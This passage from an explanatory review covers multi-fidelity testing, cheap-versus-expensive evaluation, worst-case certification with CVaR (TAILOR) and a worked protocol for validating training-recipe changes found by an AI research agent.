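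Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) use a similar correction to train AI research agents. Running every program an agent writes is slow, so a language model predicts most of the scores. For about 10% of the groups of attempts, the system also runs the programs. It uses the paired predicted and real scores to fit a curve that converts predictions into real scores, and it gives the real results more weight when the predictions are poor. Training was three to four times as fast as training on real runs alone and did at least as well. They also prove that uncorrected bias adds an error term to their performance guarantee, which further training cannot remove. However, the curve can only rise or stay level, so it can't reverse a wrong ranking. If the language model predicts a higher score for a broken program than for a good one, the broken program's corrected score will still be at least as high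 as the good one's.

### Dividing a budget between cheap and expensive tests

The funnel that found Lion sent candidates through a fixed series of increasingly large tests. With multi-fidelity methods, each result is instead used to choose what to test next and how accurately. These methods treat tests in the target environment as the highest fidelity and tests that need fewer resources as lower fidelities.

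*Optimal Multi-Fidelity Best-Arm Identification* (Poiani, Degenne and colleagues, 2024) studies how to find the best of several candidates at the lowest total cost. It assumes the experimenter knows what each kind of test costs and the most its average result can differ from the target's. Suppose a simulator's averages can differ by at most 3 points and, after enough runs to average out the noise, A scores 80, B 70 and C 76. In the target, A must score at least 77 and B at most 73, so the experimenter can discard B without testing it there. C could score up to 79, so choosing between A and C requires more accurate tests.

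Their algorithm, MF-GRAD, works roughly as follows:

1. Test every candidate once at every fidelity.
2. Use the results so far to adjust how spending is divided among the possible tests, favoring those that give the most information per unit of cost about which candidate is best.
3. Run the next test in line with that division.
4. Stop when the evidence that one candidate beats all the others is strong enough.

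The algorithm picks a wrong candidate with probability at most δ, a limit the experimenter sets. As δ approaches zero, the algorithm's expected cost approaches the lowest possible for any algorithm with the same guarantee.

The lower bound on cost shows how much a cheap test is worth. Suppose A leads B by 0.5 in both source and target, each run has noise with a standard deviation of 1, and δ is 5%. Testing only in the target takes at least 68 runs. If a source run costs 1% as much as a target run, testing only in the source costs at least the following, in units of one target run:

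| Largest possible source error ξ | Lead that the error cannot explain | Source runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 68 | 0.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 190 | 1.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 1,700 | 17 |
| 0.25 | 0 | No number is enough | – |

Only the part of the lead above 2ξ counts toward the guarantee, as with the earlier bound of 2ε. The guarantee fails if the true error is larger than the assumed ξ, and source trials cannot rule that out.

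Bayesian optimization can learn the relationship between tests instead of assuming a limit on the error. McDonald, Koscher and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization over Multiple Experimental Fidelities Accelerates Automated Discovery of Drug Molecules*, used it in an automated laboratory to look for molecules that block an enzyme called histone deacetylase. They had three tests:

- A computer prediction of how well the molecule fits the enzyme (docking), at a cost of 0.01.
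- A laboratory measurement at one concentration, at a cost of 0.2.
- A full curve over many concentrations, at a cost of 1.

A statistical model predicts every molecule's result on every test, with an uncertainty. The algorithm picks the molecule and test with the highest expected improvement, after adjusting the uncertainty for cost. It repeats this until the batch is full, then uses the batch's results to update the model before the next round.

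In the first round, it chose 3,385 molecules for docking, 261 for the single measurement and none for a full curve. In the second, it chose 380, 336 and 8. The laboratory could not make all of them, but the two rounds took a month and produced several new inhibitors that work at concentrations below one micromolar. None was as potent as a known natural inhibitor. The molecule ranked first in docking blocked only 11% of the enzyme's activity.

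McDonald and colleagues did not run a competing method in the laboratory, so their evidence about when this approach is better comes from existing data on five other proteins. The approach did best when the cheap and expensive tests were weakly to moderately correlated and the molecules were diverse. On one protein, it found top molecules about 30% faster than the next best method. A funnel did better when the correlation was strong, since the cheap tests were then reliable. When the tests were almost uncorrelated, using only the most accurate one was best.

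Yen, Siah and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea in *Data Mixture Optimization* to choosing how much of a language model's training text should come from each source, such as Wikipedia or computer code. They trained 472 models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters. The best mixture changed with model size, but smaller models still helped predict results for the largest ones, especially when they were close in size. A predictor trained on half of the billion-parameter runs explained 75% of the variation in loss on Wikipedia text in the other half. Adding runs with 700 million parameters raised this to 96%, and also adding all the models smaller than that brought no further gain.

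Their method found the best mixture 2.6 times as fast as a method that varied only the length of training, and 3.3 times as fast as random search. But these speedups come from a simulator they fitted to the 472 runs, each of which had only 196 training steps. The speedups are therefore source results too, and still need to be tested in full-scale training.

Running only a small part of the usual test can also save compute. *AdaEva* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on systems that use language models to evolve algorithms. One of its two versions, successive halving, tests all candidates on a few problems, drops the worst, tests the rest on more problems, and repeats. The other, racing, drops a candidate only when a statistical test shows it is worse. With the same number of problem runs, the two versions examined 2.5 to 10.1 times as many candidates as full testing did.

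The researchers then scored the resulting algorithms on held-out problems, most of which differed in size or origin from those used in the search. Racing had the best average rank in eight of the 14 combinations of system, problem type and language model, and the second best in two. Testing every candidate on every problem was worst or second worst in 11. The comparison excludes the resources used to generate the extra candidates with a language model.

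Testing on very few problems fails when different candidates do best on different problems. In bin packing, where the goal is to fit items into as few bins as possible, a set of candidates ranked in the same order on every problem, so one problem was enough. On a varied set of mathematical functions, candidates chosen by a single test scored 0.20, while every other strategy scored above 0.33.

### Searching for hard cases and certifying the result

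Average scores can hide a small group of cases where a candidate does badly. To find such cases, *RAISE* searches every five generations for the mix of inputs, within a stated distance of the training data, on which the current best rule does worst. It adds this mix to the tests and rescores all the rules.

Liu and colleagues trained bin-packing rules on one family of item sizes and tested them on five others. Ordinary evolutionary search produced a rule that used 4.8% more bins than the theoretical minimum. Best fit, a simple rule that puts each item in the fullest bin with room for it, used 1.9% more than the minimum. *RAISE* used 1.7% more with a distance limit of 0.002, but 2.9% more with a limit of 0.001 and about 2% more with limits of 0.005 and 0.010. The main results use 0.002, which did best of the four limits on these same tests, so the small lead over best fit may come partly from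 selecting that limit. *RAISE* also has no formal guarantee, because its search may miss the hardest case.

*Robustness Starts with the Objective* (Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues, 2026) offers a guarantee for heuristics that manage computer systems. Its method, TAILOR, compares a new heuristic, H′, with the existing one, H, on the same workloads. Let Δ be the cost of H′ minus the cost of H, so a negative value is an improvement. TAILOR scores H′ by the average of the worst 5% of these differences, known as the conditional value at risk (CVaR).

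If this average is below zero for the whole population of workloads, two things follow. The overall average must also be below zero, because it cannot be higher than the average of the worst 5%. And the new heuristic must be closer to the best possible cost, OPT, in its own worst 5% of cases:

CVaR(H′ − OPT) ≤ CVaR(H − OPT) + CVaR(Δ)

This holds because H′ − OPT is the sum of H − OPT and Δ. The worst 5% average of a sum is at most the sum of the two worst 5% averages, since the two quantities may not be at their worst on the same workloads. If CVaR(Δ) is negative, CVaR(H′ − OPT) must be smaller than CVaR(H − OPT), and we can conclude this without calculating OPT. The new heuristic may still be worse than the old one on individual workloads.

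A search that used CVaR could still overfit, so TAILOR certifies the finished heuristic on new workloads. With n workloads, a standard inequality limits how far the observed distribution can understate the true one. With 99% confidence, the error is at most √(ln(100)/2n), or one percentage point for 23,026 workloads. TAILOR assumes that the unseen worst 1% of workloads all have the largest possible loss, M. The upper limit on CVaR(Δ) is then

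0.8 × (average of the worst 4% observed) + 0.2 × M

If the worst 4% average is −5 and M is 10, the limit is −2 and the heuristic passes. With the same observed results but an M of 30, the limit is +2 and the result is inconclusive.

One case study concerns which requests to accept into a batch on a graphics processor, and it uses records from Microsoft's Azure cloud. The existing rule accepts requests in order of arrival. The searches used two days of records, and the tests used five later days. The table shows averages over five searches with each objective, relative to the existing rule's average performance.

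| What the search optimized | Average improvement | Streams that got worse | Change in cost, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference | 29.8% | 7.5% | +9.2% |
| Average difference, with hard cases added | 39.0% | 10.4% | +12.2% |
| *RAISE* | 35.5% | 7.4% | +8.6% |
| 95th percentile of the difference | 12.3% | 0.2% | −4.1% |
| Worst 5% average (TAILOR) | 12.3% | under 0.01% | −6.0% |

The heuristics optimized for the average turned away low-value requests to wait for better ones. This worked on long streams, but short streams ended before the better requests arrived. The hard cases in *RAISE* varied in request value but not in stream length, the feature that caused the failures. Adding hard streams of various lengths didn't help, because the search still averaged the losses on them with gains elsewhere. TAILOR avoided the losses but gave up more than half of the average improvement.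 TAILOR had no such trade-off in the other two case studies, where it also had the best average.

TAILOR certified the results of 24 of 35 searches, covering six of seven benchmarks. Each search had a budget of $30, and certification took about 28,000 workloads per benchmark. Karimi and colleagues ruled out an eighth benchmark in advance because the existing rule was already optimal on about 35% of its workloads, so no replacement could improve the average of the worst 5%.

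Searching for the worst cases on small problems, where the best possible result is practical to calculate, produced heuristics that didn't reliably handle larger problems. On one packing benchmark, these heuristics did worse than the existing rule on 11% of large workloads, compared with 0.08% for heuristics from TAILOR.

The certificate covers only the population of workloads that the test workloads came from, so a new mix of requests requires a new certificate. Someone must also work out M from the program and the limits on its inputs, which can be difficult. The certificate doesn't cover running time, and many of the heuristics for placing servers exceeded their time allowance on the certification workloads.

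The 99% confidence applies to one fixed candidate. If an experimenter submits 100 candidates and keeps any that pass, the chance of at least one false certificate could be far above 1%. Requiring 99.99% confidence for each candidate would keep the total risk at or below 1%. Testing 100 times as many candidates therefore only doubles the number of workloads required, from 23,026 to 46,052. The candidates must still be fixed before the test, because an experimenter that revises them after seeing the results is using the certification data to search.

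### A worked protocol

This invented example applies these ideas to a training recipe. An agent has found four changes, A to D, that improve a small model's accuracy. The researchers have a budget of 30 training runs on the larger target model. Results on that model vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.4 points.

1. **Record where each finding was tested.** For each change, the researchers write down the model size, dataset, length of training, version of the evaluator, number of repeated runs and number of candidates the agent tried. This follows the Dublin study's proposal to store the conditions of every finding and retest it when they change. An entry might read "Change C: +0.6 points, 100 million parameters, ten classes, one run, best of 120 trials". The last two items warn that luck may have inflated the gain.

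2. **Fix the prediction in advance.** Before any target run, they write that the final recipe will beat the old one by at least 0.5 points on a named test. They also note that C may reverse, because it is a form of regularization. Without a fixed prediction, they could look at ten measures and report whichever improved. If each has a 5% chance of improving by luck and the measures are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one will.

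3. **Test the changes singly and together.** Four changes can be on or off in 16 combinations, and the researchers run each combination once. The effect of A is the average of the eight runs with A minus the average of the eight without it, with a standard error of 0.2 points. Spending 15 runs on the old recipe and each change alone, three times each, would give a standard error of 0.33 and say nothing about how the changes combine. If C and D were always on or off together, the scores could not reveal which one mattered, as Chen and colleagues prove for ideas that never vary separately. Suppose the estimated effects are +0.9 for A, +0.6 for B, −0.5 for C and +0.1 for D. The researchers keep A and B.

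4. **Reserve an untouched target test.** The first 16 runs helped choose the recipe, so they probably overstate its gain. The researchers spend the remaining 14 runs on a new comparison, with seven runs each of the old and new recipes, new random seeds, and test cases that nobody has used. If the new recipe is 1.2 points better, the 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to 1.6. The gain is smaller than the 1.5 points that the first runs suggested, but it meets the prediction. If they now adjust the recipe, they will need another untouched test.

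5. **Retest when conditions change.** A new dataset, model size or evaluator is an obvious reason to retest, but a larger search budget can matter too. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, compared three evolutionary search strategies on five tasks. On one task, the strategy that looked worst with a single starting program was the best with forty.

Running every combination of 20 changes, as many as in Karpathy's test at 24 layers, would take over a million runs. A balanced design can test all 20 in 24 runs, with each change on in half of them. Leaving out one change at a time would take 21 runs, including one of the full recipe, but the balanced design would make the standard error of each effect less than a third as large, because every run contributes to every estimate. The balanced design assumes that the effect of one change depends little on the others, so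 the researchers should still compare the final combination with the original recipe.

Paired runs between full tests can reveal an unannounced change. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.8, researchers could run 20 new cases in both environments every month. The average target-minus-source difference would normally shift by about 0.2 between months, so a shift of more than 0.4 would justify repeating the reserved comparison. The shift alone wouldn't show that the new policy had lost its advantage, because the old policy's results might have changed by the same amount.
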